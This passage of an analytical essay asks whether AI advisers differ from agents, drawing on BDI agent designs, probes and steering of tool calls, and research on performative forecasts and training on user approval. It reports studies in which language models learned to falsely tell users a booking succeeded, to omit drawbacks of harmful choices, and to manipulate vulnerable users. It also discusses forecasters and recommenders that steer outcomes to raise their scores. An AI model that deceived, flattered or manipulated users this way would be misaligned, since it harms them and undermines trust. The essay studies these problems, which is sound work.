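If a programmer deletes the execute line, the program stops buying tickets, but it also stops showing the traveller anything, because displaying a message is an action too. To get an adviser, the programmer has to replace the line with one that can only display messages. The result could be a one-shot adviser, which runs the loop once to answer a question, or a standing adviser, which keeps looping and displays a message when there is news.

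| What remains | Use in a one-shot adviser | Use in a standing adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Timetables, seats, fog | The same, kept up to date |
| Desires | What to rank the options by | The same |
| Plan library | Source of options | The same |
| Event queue | Holds the question | Holds questions and news |
| Option generator and deliberation | Find and rank the options | The same |
| Intention store | None | Shows which news matters |
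| Collecting events | None | Brings in cancellations and changes of mind |
| Dropping steps | None | Stop warnings about a train he has already taken |

The one-shot adviser can send the selected option straight from deliberation to the printer, and it needs any partial plan for fitting a taxi to a flight only temporarily. The standing adviser does need the store, though the entries there can be attributed commitments.

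Rao and Georgeff's own application, OASIS, is harder to classify. This air-traffic system, then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data, ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and others for shared tasks such as modelling the wind. The agent that worked out the best landing order kept to it until it believed that all the aircraft had landed in that order, or that the next one couldn't make its assigned time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still land on time, the agent didn't recalculate the order, although under decision theory it should have.

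OASIS gave its directives to flow controllers, so it was an adviser when it came to flying the aircraft. But it chose the landing order itself and was committed to it. Controllers presumably couldn't have worked with an order that changed with every gust of wind. An adviser may therefore need persistent commitments if people are acting on its advice while it is still advising them.

Without the execute step, the program can't fill in a plan's details later, so advising can take more planning at the outset than acting does. In the practical version of the loop, plans contain subgoals, and the program chooses how to achieve each one when it gets to it. At 22:00, the plan to take the flight may include "get to the airport" without specifying a taxi or a bus. A program that executes the plan can leave that choice until morning. A one-shot adviser built from the same code would print "get to the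 airport" and stop, so a traveller who wanted a full itinerary would need a program that planned further ahead.

### Pending, active, suspended and dropped

Programming languages for agents often record what the agent is doing about each goal. In *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues distinguish four states that a goal can be in.

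| State | What the agent is doing about the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Considering it, with no plan running | Book a hotel in Lyon, perhaps |
| Waiting | Checking that something stays true, and so far it has | Keep the phone charged |
| Active | Making or carrying out a plan for it | Buy the plane ticket |
| Suspended | Pausing it and watching for a reason to reconsider | Finish a report, after the trip |

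An agent can drop a goal from any of these states with no further action, but it may have to clean up before aborting an active goal. If the traveller decides not to go to Lyon after buying the ticket, the agent may need to request a refund and tell his colleague.

The kind of goal also matters. An agent with a goal to *perform* a task is finished once it completes a plan for the task. An agent with a goal to *achieve* a state of affairs checks whether the plan brought that state about, and plans again if it didn't.

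In their running example, a rescue robot, Alpha, is searching an area after an air crash. When it finds a survivor with a broken leg, it suspends the search and takes on the goal of getting the survivor to the base. Later it sets out to help another robot, but aborts that goal when it hears that the other robot has managed without it, and resumes its search. A short companion paper by Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, reports that a prototype of around 700 lines of code runs this scenario successfully.

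In *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents*, a goal's state determines how the goal may influence the agent's behaviour. A one-shot adviser has no later behaviour to influence, so suspending one of its active goals would change nothing, and aborting one would leave nothing to clean up. The adviser can still use the same labels to describe its client's goals, for example to avoid recommending hotels for a trip that the traveller has suspended.

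In some designs, the agent doesn't adopt its own goals. *APIA* (Meyer and Inclezan, 2021) builds on an architecture in which the agent's controller selects or abandons the goal, while the agent starts and stops plans for achieving it. A counter tracks how far the agent is through its current plan. On each pass, the agent attempts the next step, which may fail, and records the attempt. If a programmer deleted the attempt, the counter would have no progress to track, and the program would probably choose the same next step on every pass. But the controller's choice of goal would still affect which plans the program considered.

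### Reasoning that starts after the plan is finished

The test so far has turned an acting system into an advising one by removing a step. Going the other way, by connecting a planner to something that executes its plans, can be harder. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014), in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, complain that AI researchers have built many planners but very few actors. One reason is that a planner is easy to package, since it takes in a problem and outputs a plan. They hold that acting needs its own reasoning, much of it during the action.

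They describe a traveller going from Trento, in Italy, to Canberra. Before leaving, the traveller books the long flight and some other tickets, but leaves lunch at Milan airport open. Several kinds of reasoning are still to come:

- *Refinement* breaks a step into smaller ones. "Take the train" becomes buying a ticket, finding the platform, waiting, and finding the right carriage and seat.
- *Monitoring* compares what happens with what the plan assumed, and would pick up a delay in Hong Kong.
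- *Repair* changes the plan when it no longer works, for instance because the delay means missing the last connection to Canberra.

Their other example is the port of Bremen, which handles millions of cars a year. The overall plan for a car has six steps: unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat and deliver. This plan never changes, so nobody needs a planner to produce it. The difficulty is carrying it out. The machinery can't execute "store" as a single command, because storing a car means registering it, finding a free space and getting a truck to move it. The space may become unavailable in the meantime. A ship's request for a gate to take its cars may also be refused.

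So changing where the output goes isn't always enough. Ghallab and colleagues accept that it can be enough where conditions are fixed, as with an automated lawnmower. The booking program works under similarly fixed conditions, since the payment system accepts purchases in one format and either confirms or rejects them.

But this extra reasoning may not belong only to executors. Refinement is planning in finer detail, monitoring is largely forming beliefs and comparing them with the plan, and repair is planning again. A car's navigation system does all three without steering the car. It breaks the route into turns, detects when the driver misses one, and finds a new route.

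The navigation system can do this because it receives information during the journey, whereas a printed itinerary can't respond to anything. This suggests that the direction in which information flows matters as much as what the system is connected to. An executor in a changing world needs feedback, and a standing adviser that gets the same feedback can use much of the same reasoning. The driver still steers, though Ghallab and colleagues think the line between acting and merely executing is blurred and may move as an actor learns.

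### Software around a language model

A language model produces text, and whether that text leads to action depends on the software around the model. A *tool call* is text in an agreed format that specifies an action for this software to carry out, such as running a search or sending an email. The action happens only if the software executes the call.

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, recommends putting much of the machinery for acting in this surrounding software. In his example, an overheating alert arrives from an electric service vehicle:

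1. A goal manager turns the alert into a diagnosis task.
2. A planner, which is often a language model, suggests that fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery cells. It proposes fetching temperature maps, running a simulation and, if the risk is high, limiting the vehicle's power.
3. A verifier checks this against known faults and the operator's rules.
4. A router turns each proposed step into an exact tool call, and a gateway checks the details and runs the simulation.
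5. If the predicted risk exceeds a set limit, a supervisor authorises the reduction in power, which can be undone. If any check fails, the system leaves the vehicle alone and alerts a person.

Nowaczyk compares these parts with beliefs, desires and intentions. A generative model may draft a plan, but the software adopts it, commits to it, monitors it and revises it. A candidate goal becomes an intention by passing an "adoption filter", such as a feasibility check or a person's approval. The chapter gives design advice and doesn't test whether this approach works better than the alternatives. It does show that a system can have adopted plans even if its language model only advises.

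Other agents leave more to the model. In the ReAct pattern, which Nowaczyk also describes, the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, and sees the result of each call before continuing. If the software runs every call, the model's output determines what the agent does and when.

Coding assistants let the user switch a model between recommending and acting. In the plan mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, the model can read a project's files and draft a plan, but it can't edit the files until the user approves. The same model can then make the edits. Plan mode changes more than the model's permissions, however, because Claude Code also adds a notice to the model's input saying that it is in plan mode. The example therefore doesn't clearly show that only the connections differ.

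Suppose instead that someone blocked the edits without telling the model. A model fixing a bug might get an error, try again and then look for another way to change the file. In Thangarajah and colleagues' terms, it would behave like an agent with an achievement goal, which makes a new plan when the old one fails. A model that was only drafting a plan would have no reason to try to change the file. Blocking an executor's output therefore doesn't make the executor an adviser, and one way to tell the two apart is to see how they respond when an action fails.

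An agent that stays on all day must also decide when to act, which Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls the activation problem. In his example, an assistant receives a critical warning from its user's workplace, several family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. It has to interrupt with the warning, save the health alert for a pause and summarise the messages later. If one of the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, the order would change. Ferreira points out that a lasting intention doesn't settle when to act on it. He proposes an "activation gate" that weighs the situation against the agent's commitments, authority and uncertainty.

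This is a theory without experiments, and it also applies to advisers. A standing adviser that can only display messages must still choose when to display them. Philosophers who think acting requires a proximal intention (an intention to do something now) could attribute one to this adviser, but it would be an intention to display a message.

### Correct reasoning, different action

In the office program, the programmer decides where the top-ranked option goes. A language model has learned to get from a calculation to an action, and it may not have learned this very well.

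*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemma2 27B, a medium-sized model from Google. In 64 games of 50 turns each, the model pressed buttons that gave different random rewards and had to collect as much as it could. UCB, a standard method for such games, scores each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus if the player has rarely tried it. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

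Schmied and colleagues told the model to write out the method, calculate the scores and act on them. In 87% of cases, its written calculation identified the right button. Even then, it often pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58%) instead of the one with the highest score (21%). They give the 58% figure as 64% in their introduction, but the pattern is the same.

The written scores may have had only a weak effect on the model's choice of button. This explanation is simpler than likening the model to the traveller who judges it best to get up but stays in bed. When the researchers had the agent try every button at the start, the same model came close to the standard method's results. A much smaller version, with 2 billion parameters, mostly repeated whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action brought low rewards. Training on rewards from the games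 made the small model explore more, and Schmied and colleagues report that it also narrowed the gap between knowing and doing.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can reach a correct evaluation without acting on it. It doesn't show an adopted plan or what started each press. A programmer could connect evaluation to action from outside the model, with a few lines of code that read the scores and press the highest-scoring button. The model would then be an adviser, and the system as a whole would play better. Gemma2 dates from 2024, and Schmied and colleagues call for research on more advanced models.

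### Reading a tool call before it happens

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of what it is about to do. For each token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read specific information from hidden states.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) used a probe to test whether a model's hidden states indicate that a task needs a tool. The researchers trained the probe on hidden states from just before the model began its answer, using 900 examples, and tested it on 2,250 other tasks. Its AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random task that needs a tool above a random task that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe still scored above 0.9 in one case where the model completely failed to express this information in its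 answer.

That result concerns something like an evaluation. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also trained a probe to predict whether the model would actually call a tool. On sets of arithmetic and factual questions, this second probe reached a correlation of at least 0.4 (0 is guessing, 1 is perfect prediction) across large parts of nearly every model. The signal was clearest in the late layers and near the end of the prompt.

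These probes show that a simple classifier can predict a tool call before the model makes it, but not that the hidden states already encode a decision to make one. Someone who sees dark clouds can predict that a traveller will take an umbrella before the traveller has thought about it, and a probe may similarly pick up features of a question that usually lead to a tool call. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether its behaviour changes.

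Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, did this with Qwen3-8B, a small model that starts every tool call with a special marker. Changing one verb in a coding request could determine whether the model's response began with that marker. The model called a tool when asked to *write* a function and replied in ordinary text when asked to *discuss* it. The researchers kept 500 pairs of prompts where the verb had this effect, using 300 to study the model and holding back 200 for testing.

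At layer 24, they took the hidden state at the end of each prompt and averaged the difference between the two versions:

```
μ = average of ( state after "write" − state after "discuss" )
```

Adding the direction μ to the hidden state for a "discuss" prompt made the model call a tool, and subtracting it from the state for a "write" prompt made the model reply in text. The same direction was then applied to tasks it wasn't derived from.

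| Where they applied μ | Text replies that became calls when they added it | Calls that became text replies when they subtracted it |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back coding prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database queries and email | 100% | 100% |
| Long telecom conversations from a benchmark | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Requests with no action verb | not applicable | 93.1% |

For the second row, they rescaled μ for each kind of task. In the telecom conversations, a random change of the same size altered only 1.5% of the calls and none of the text replies.

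This is the best evidence here for a trigger inside a language model. The same direction works for a database query and for an email, so it seems to encode whether to call a tool, but little about which tool or why. It isn't the only thing that matters, because the model still made most of its calls in the long conversations after the direction was removed. The perfect scores in the first row come from prompts that the researchers selected because the verb made a difference.

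The vector might instead represent what the user seems to want, such as "this person is asking for something to be done", which would make it more like a belief than a trigger. A follow-up experiment could add μ to a "discuss" prompt and ask the model what the user had requested. If the model reported a request for code, the vector would have changed how the model interpreted the prompt. If it correctly reported a request for discussion but called the tool anyway, the vector would look much more like a trigger.

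### A default that advice has to suppress

The vector's origin is also relevant to the dispute about connections. Prompts for tool-using models contain standing text that assigns the model a role, describes the available tools and specifies the call format. Gong and colleagues found that this text gives the model a strong tendency to call a tool before it reads any particular verb. The average probability of a call was about 0.85 with a neutral request and about 0.004 with an analysis verb such as "discuss". The description of the call format alone brought the probability close to one, and removing it nearly eliminated calls.

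Execution verbs mostly leave the tendency in place, while analysis verbs activate features that suppress it. The same mechanism appeared in seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families.

In these models, the prompt prepares the model to act, and a request for analysis adds something that stops it. Philosophers who say that a further state must start the action describe something closer to the reverse, a traveller who has a plan and needs something extra to get up. The models' pattern is probably a result of training for tool use, so it is weak evidence about agents in general, but it does show that acting needn't require a state that advising lacks.

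It also weakens the comparison with the office program. A programmer who connects a language model to tools usually describes the tools in the prompt, which changes the model's hidden states before it produces anything. This makes it hard to vary the model's connections separately from what happens inside it. The cleanest test would keep the prompt identical and change only whether the software carries out the calls. The model's first call would be the same either way, and any difference would appear only after the software returned a result.

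### Plan, prediction or trigger

A trigger at the end of a prompt doesn't show that the model had a plan beforehand. Poetry provides better evidence of planning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, possible rhyme words are active inside it before it writes the line's first word. In one example, the first line ended in "grab it", and the possible rhymes included "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

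This partly resembles Bratman's partial plan, because the model represents the end of the line early and that representation affects how it fills in the rest. Changing the representation changed the whole line, whereas a probe alone might have detected only a forecast of the last word. It is less clear that the model had adopted one of the candidate words, since several were active together. The plan, if it is one, also concerns the model's own text. A one-shot adviser writing an itinerary could plan its next sentence this way without any commitment to the trip.

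Researchers would need a delay between the choice and the action to tell an adopted plan from a prediction or a trigger. Suppose an agent has to choose between a night train and an early flight that are equally good, but can't book until the ticket office opens ten turns later. It chooses in written reasoning, which the researchers then remove so that it can't reread the answer. In the meantime, it answers unrelated questions, receives an invitation to dinner at nine, and a colleague asks it where to meet the traveller.

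The researchers would first train a probe to predict "train" or "flight" from the agent's hidden states during the wait. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used a similar method over a shorter period. It recorded hidden states just before a model's reasoning began, at several points during it and at its end, and trained probes at these points to predict whether the model would call a tool. In the booking experiment, a signal that appeared only when the office opened would suggest that the agent was making its choice then. If no signal remained after the researchers removed the written reasoning, the plan had probably been in the text all along.

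If there is a signal during the wait, the researchers could change it from "train" to "flight" and watch what the agent does:

- If the signal is an adopted plan, the agent should book the flight. It should also accept the dinner, which no longer clashes with anything, and send the colleague to the airport.
- If it is only a prediction, the agent may *say* that it will take the flight, but it should still book the train.
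- If it is a trigger, changing it early should have little effect on which ticket the agent buys, while subtracting it when the office opens should stop or delay the purchase.

The researchers could run the same test with an agent that only advises the traveller and cannot book. If the traveller made the choice and told the adviser, the adviser should also accept or decline the dinner on his behalf and direct the colleague correctly. Until the office opens, its hidden states might look much like the booking agent's. If the traveller changed his mind, that would help to tell the two agents apart, because the adviser should simply correct its record.

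## Does better advice require pursuing outcomes?

An adviser that just corrects its record when the traveller changes his mind is not trying to influence whether he goes. Several writers on AI doubt that a very good adviser could stay that way, because good advice has to allow for what the client will do with it. If a consultant knows that her client dawdles whenever he hears that he has plenty of time, she should take that into account, and doing so seems close to choosing her words so that he arrives.

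Selecting advice for its effect is a further step beyond representing that effect. The consultant represents an effect of her advice when she predicts that her client will dawdle. She selects advice for its effect if she tells him that the 22:00 train leaves at 21:45 because that will get him to the platform on time. She can make the same prediction and still tell him the true time.

### Explaining a plan

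Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation Karnofsky was criticising. In his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he argued that the tool's two jobs, finding the best action and summarising the calculation, are both harder than they sound.

A planner for hard problems can't try every action. Anyone can count the moves in a solution to a Rubik's Cube, but according to Yudkowsky it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 moves or fewer. A planner that outdid people on such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, so its answers would depend on how it searched as well as on the user's goal.

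Summarising is also difficult. If someone had asked the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommended a pawn move, the full answer would have been a tree of billions of possible continuations, from which an adviser has to select a small part. Yudkowsky thinks that a designer who specified how to make this selection would end up with a program that models the user, predicts how accurate the user's beliefs would be after each possible explanation, and chooses an explanation on that basis.

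He adapts an example from a reader's comment to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports that he will certainly die soon. The patient believes it and kills himself, so the disease is gone, the cure cost nothing and the report was accurate. Scoring explanations by how well things turn out for the user would instead reward helpful falsehoods, such as the consultant's 21:45.

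Yudkowsky is right that explaining a hard plan takes some model of the reader, because the consultant can't decide what to leave out without knowing what the traveller already knows. But his imagined program also scores explanations by the reader's predicted reaction. A designer could instead write rules for explanations that don't mention reactions, such as "list the three facts that would change the ranking most if they were false". A program free to choose its words by their effect would probably explain some things better, and its advantage is greatest for plans that nobody can check. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a DNA sequence for a protein that supposedly cures cancer. A list of three facts is little help there, because the reader has to take all three on trust.

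### Choosing what to find out

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act will outperform systems that only compute answers, even at computing answers. Some data are more useful than others, so a learner that chooses what to look at next can learn faster. A medical trial that analyses results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. An experiment that shifts its measurements towards whatever proves hardest to estimate can gain 50% or more over one that divides them evenly.

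Suppose the consultant has time for one phone call before the traveller needs an answer, and can ask about either engineering works on the line or fog at the airport. She should ask about fog, because on the earlier figures that call would move her estimate of 0.85 for the flight by 0.21 on average, while a call about the works would move her estimate of 0.95 for the train by an average of 0.08.

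She chooses this call for its effect on her own estimate. An adviser that chooses its own data and computations pursues an outcome, which is knowing more, but it can still report whatever its estimates turn out to be. Gwern's examples make a good case for letting advisers choose what to look up, but they are much weaker evidence that advisers must also choose what to tell people based on the effects of telling them.

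Investigating something can also change it. The consultant could test whether berths are still available by reserving the last one. An adviser rewarded for being certain could make the world more predictable instead of learning about it, a danger that Gwern also mentions. A designer can restrict the adviser to a list of harmless enquiries, but the adviser will then miss some information.

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. The proof compares the best possible systems of each type. It doesn't show that an adviser has to steer anyone to give a good answer, or that an agent would report its answers honestly.

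Gwern's economic argument is more convincing, but it concerns what people will buy. Drivers want to reach their destination more than they want excellent directions. In automated trading, if a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the overall speed. These are good reasons to expect programs that act to replace many that only advise. Gwern also points out that drivers who follow Google Maps change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. Google Maps can have that effect even if it scores routes for one driver at a time and never chooses a route for its effect on traffic.

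### The plan that connects the adviser

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong considers a tool that is asked for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is itself one of those resources, and an unusually clever one, so Armstrong argues that the best plan for almost any goal is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This needn't be explicit in the plan, which might make the tool an agent only as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

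A commenter objected that a tool told to do something limited and then stop wouldn't create agents that keep going. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and that the plan could still make the tool an agent.

That seems correct, and the plan may even be sensible. Suppose the traveller has a 0.95 chance of arriving if he books the night train himself, and a 0.99 chance if he gives the advising program his card details and lets it rebook at once whenever something goes wrong. An honest program that ranks plans by his chance of arriving will put the plan that gives it his card details first. It can do this without wanting the card or wanting him to take the train.

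Armstrong goes further and says that the tool is "motivated" to become an agent. A high score for a plan is a motive only if something in the program works to get the plan accepted, for example by hiding its risks. Without that, the traveller can read the suggestion and refuse. The danger is that many people would accept it without thinking and build an executor on the advice of a program with no goals. A designer could exclude plans that give the adviser new powers, though plans that do so indirectly would be hard to recognise. Armstrong says the real question is how far such toy cases carry over to real systems.

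### A forecast that makes itself true

Because people act on forecasts, an adviser rewarded only for accuracy can sometimes score better by changing what happens.

Suppose a railway has a spare crew and will run one of two extra trains to Lyon, whichever has sold more tickets by noon. The fast train arrives at half past eight and the slow one at half past nine. Each morning a program predicts which train will run and gets one point if it is right. Travellers tend to book whichever train it predicts, especially when it predicts the slow one, which is cheaper and has more seats.

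| What travellers read | Chance that the fast train runs | Chance that the slow train runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| "Fast" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "Slow" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The program's expected score is 0.8 points for naming the fast train and 0.9 for naming the slow one, although the slow train is unlikely to run unless the program names it. If training favours whatever earns the most points, the program will learn to name the slow train, and everyone with a nine o'clock meeting will be late. Its forecasts are usually right, and its score doesn't depend on arrival times.

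Asking for a probability instead of a name doesn't solve the problem. Forecasters often use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score for reporting one's true probability, as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens when it does. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If it publishes a probability p, the actual probability of a bank run becomes

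```
f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)
```

A forecast p is self-consistent if f(p) = p, which holds here for 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic rule, a standard proper scoring rule, the expected score is 0.82 for forecasting 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.52 for forecasting 0.6. But the forecaster gets the best expected score, about 0.89, by announcing that a bank run is certain. That forecast causes a run by raising its probability to about 0.95, and still exaggerates the risk.

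Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule can reward an inaccurate forecast in some situation, even when only one forecast is self-consistent. With two possible outcomes, some rules can make the error arbitrarily small, but they reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others, and they still score one self-consistent forecast higher than another. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small in general. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that proper rules can reward manipulation in two-outcome forecasts, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids this within a model that includes audits.

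*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) looks at forecasts that depend on further information. For example, the program might forecast which train will run given the ticket sales at noon. Once the sales are known, its advice no longer affects which train runs. But a program that earned points for such forecasts could gain by steering sales towards figures that made the result easy to predict, so the choice of scoring rule still matters.

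Oesterheld and colleagues also describe training that doesn't reward influence. It treats the outcomes of earlier forecasts as fixed, adjusts the forecast to fit them, and repeats. If the railway's program starts by naming the fast train, the records show that train running on 80% of days, so the adjusted program keeps naming it. If it starts with the slow train, the records show that train running on 90% of days, and the program keeps naming that one instead. Which train it settles on depends on where it starts, not on the extra 0.1 points. Travellers could still end up stuck with the slow train, but the training didn't search for that result.

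### Scoring only unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed removing the reward for influence by scoring the adviser only when nobody reads its answer. They call this design a counterfactual oracle. After the railway's program has named a train, a random draw decides what happens next. On 99 mornings out of 100, the program gets no points and shuts down, and then travellers read its answer. On the remaining morning the answer stays hidden, and an automatic system waits to see which train runs and scores the program. In symbols,

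```
reward = I × S
```

where S is the score for accuracy, and I is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 otherwise. Naming the fast train is now worth 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 points on average, and naming the slow train 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. The program should name the fast train. It can still represent how travellers would react to "slow", but their reaction can't earn it anything.

One drawback is that travellers get no advice on mornings when the program's answer is hidden. Another is that the program learns only from those mornings, so with one question a day it would get fewer than four training examples a year. Hiding answers more often would speed up its learning but leave more travellers without help.

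The program also predicts what would happen if nobody read its answers. It would give the fast train a 0.7 probability of running, but the probability is 0.8 once travellers have read that the train is likely to run. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of error in an experiment with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company made its basic profit. Otherwise it made 70% of the basic profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company with a basic profit of 6 would therefore make 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, and only a published forecast of 10.5 would come true. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

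People may want a warning to describe what would happen if nobody heeded it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that forecasting a risk should ideally prevent it. If the program warns of a dangerous crush on the platform at six, it should be forecasting what would happen if travellers ignored the warning. The paper also describes a version in which answers go unread only in the program's model of the world, so real travellers can still read every answer. This version presumably depends more on that model being right.

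The method also requires questions whose answers a machine can check. A machine can check "The night train will get you there on time" only if the traveller takes the night train on a day when he hasn't read the advice. If an answer stays hidden, he must not ask a second program of the same kind, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which he reads the second one's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose letting the adviser choose only from a short list of safe answers. That would prevent a long, manipulative message, but the railway's program has only two answers, and one of them can still do harm. They warn against using this design for questions where naming a possibility makes it likely.

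### Learners that change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning programs would exploit their influence on future data against their designers' intentions. In one test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with itself in the next round. Cooperating lowered its current reward by half a point and raised its next reward by a whole point. The researchers had the program learn only from its current reward, so it should never have cooperated.

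With ordinary training, the programs almost never learned to cooperate. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many copies at once and periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the programs then often learned to cooperate. Each program's strategy was a single number, its probability of defecting, so it could not represent the next round. The outer loop still selected behaviour for its later effects.

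These programs came to produce an effect without representing it, so looking inside an adviser for a model of its influence could miss the problem. The consultant who predicts that her client will dawdle but still prints the true time is the opposite case, because she represents an effect without choosing her advice to produce it.

Q-learning, a different method, also failed the test in 10 of 30 runs, without any outer loop. The failures required special starting conditions and happened because the program's current move tended to match its previous one, which made cooperation look better than it was.

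Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. An outer loop that selected for accuracy produced accurate recommenders sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The effect appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from changes it had made, largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but not in the recommender. The researchers built the users' reactions into the simulation, so the results show how selection can exploit such reactions but don't measure how strong they are in real life.

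### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with language models. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to get more approval from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, for example because of the weather. In another setting, the model only gave advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience and rated later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which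 made users much more likely to go ahead.

The researchers admit that this second setting is unrealistic, but in a therapy-like setting they made only 2% of users susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

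Attempts to prevent this only partly worked. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the booking assistant's training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them. The models' written reasoning sometimes described manipulating the user, usually for the user's own good, but Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply. The experiments therefore show that training selected advice for its effect on ratings, but not whether the models had ratings as a goal.

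No real users took part, but a milder case has since occurred in public. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how flattering models mislead beginners, recounts OpenAI's explanation of why a model had become too agreeable. OpenAI said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. This is the company's own explanation after the event, and other changes may have contributed.

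Researchers still disagree about where such flattery, or *sycophancy*, comes from. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training on people's preferences can increase it, because imperfect feedback can reward agreement over accuracy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that it arises mainly earlier, while models learn to predict text and then to imitate example answers. Both could be right if training on preferences strengthens a tendency that models already have.

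### Advisers trained only to predict

If sycophancy starts with imitation, a flattering adviser may be reproducing the way people write when they want approval, without pursuing approval itself. Either kind of adviser could make a traveller miss his train by praising an impossible connection, but the remedies differ. Removing rewards for approval won't stop a model from copying flattery. Bengio and colleagues try to address imitation separately, by training their Predictor to explain what people wrote instead of continuing it.

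The experiments give strong reasons not to reward an adviser for what people do after reading its advice. They provide less evidence about an adviser trained only to predict from fixed records. The ordinary learners that passed Krueger and colleagues' tests are encouraging, but they were tiny programs in artificial worlds. Williams and colleagues trained every model they studied on approval, so we can't infer from their results what a highly capable predictor would do without that training.

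Keeping the records fixed may also be difficult once people use the adviser. Suppose the railway trains twenty versions of its program only to predict, using last year's records. It tries them with real travellers for a month and keeps the one whose forecasts came true most often. A version that happens to name the slow train will be right on 90% of days, and a version that names the fast train on 80%, so the railway will probably keep the one that makes people late. It will then have selected a version for the effects of its advice, even though none of the twenty learned from those effects.
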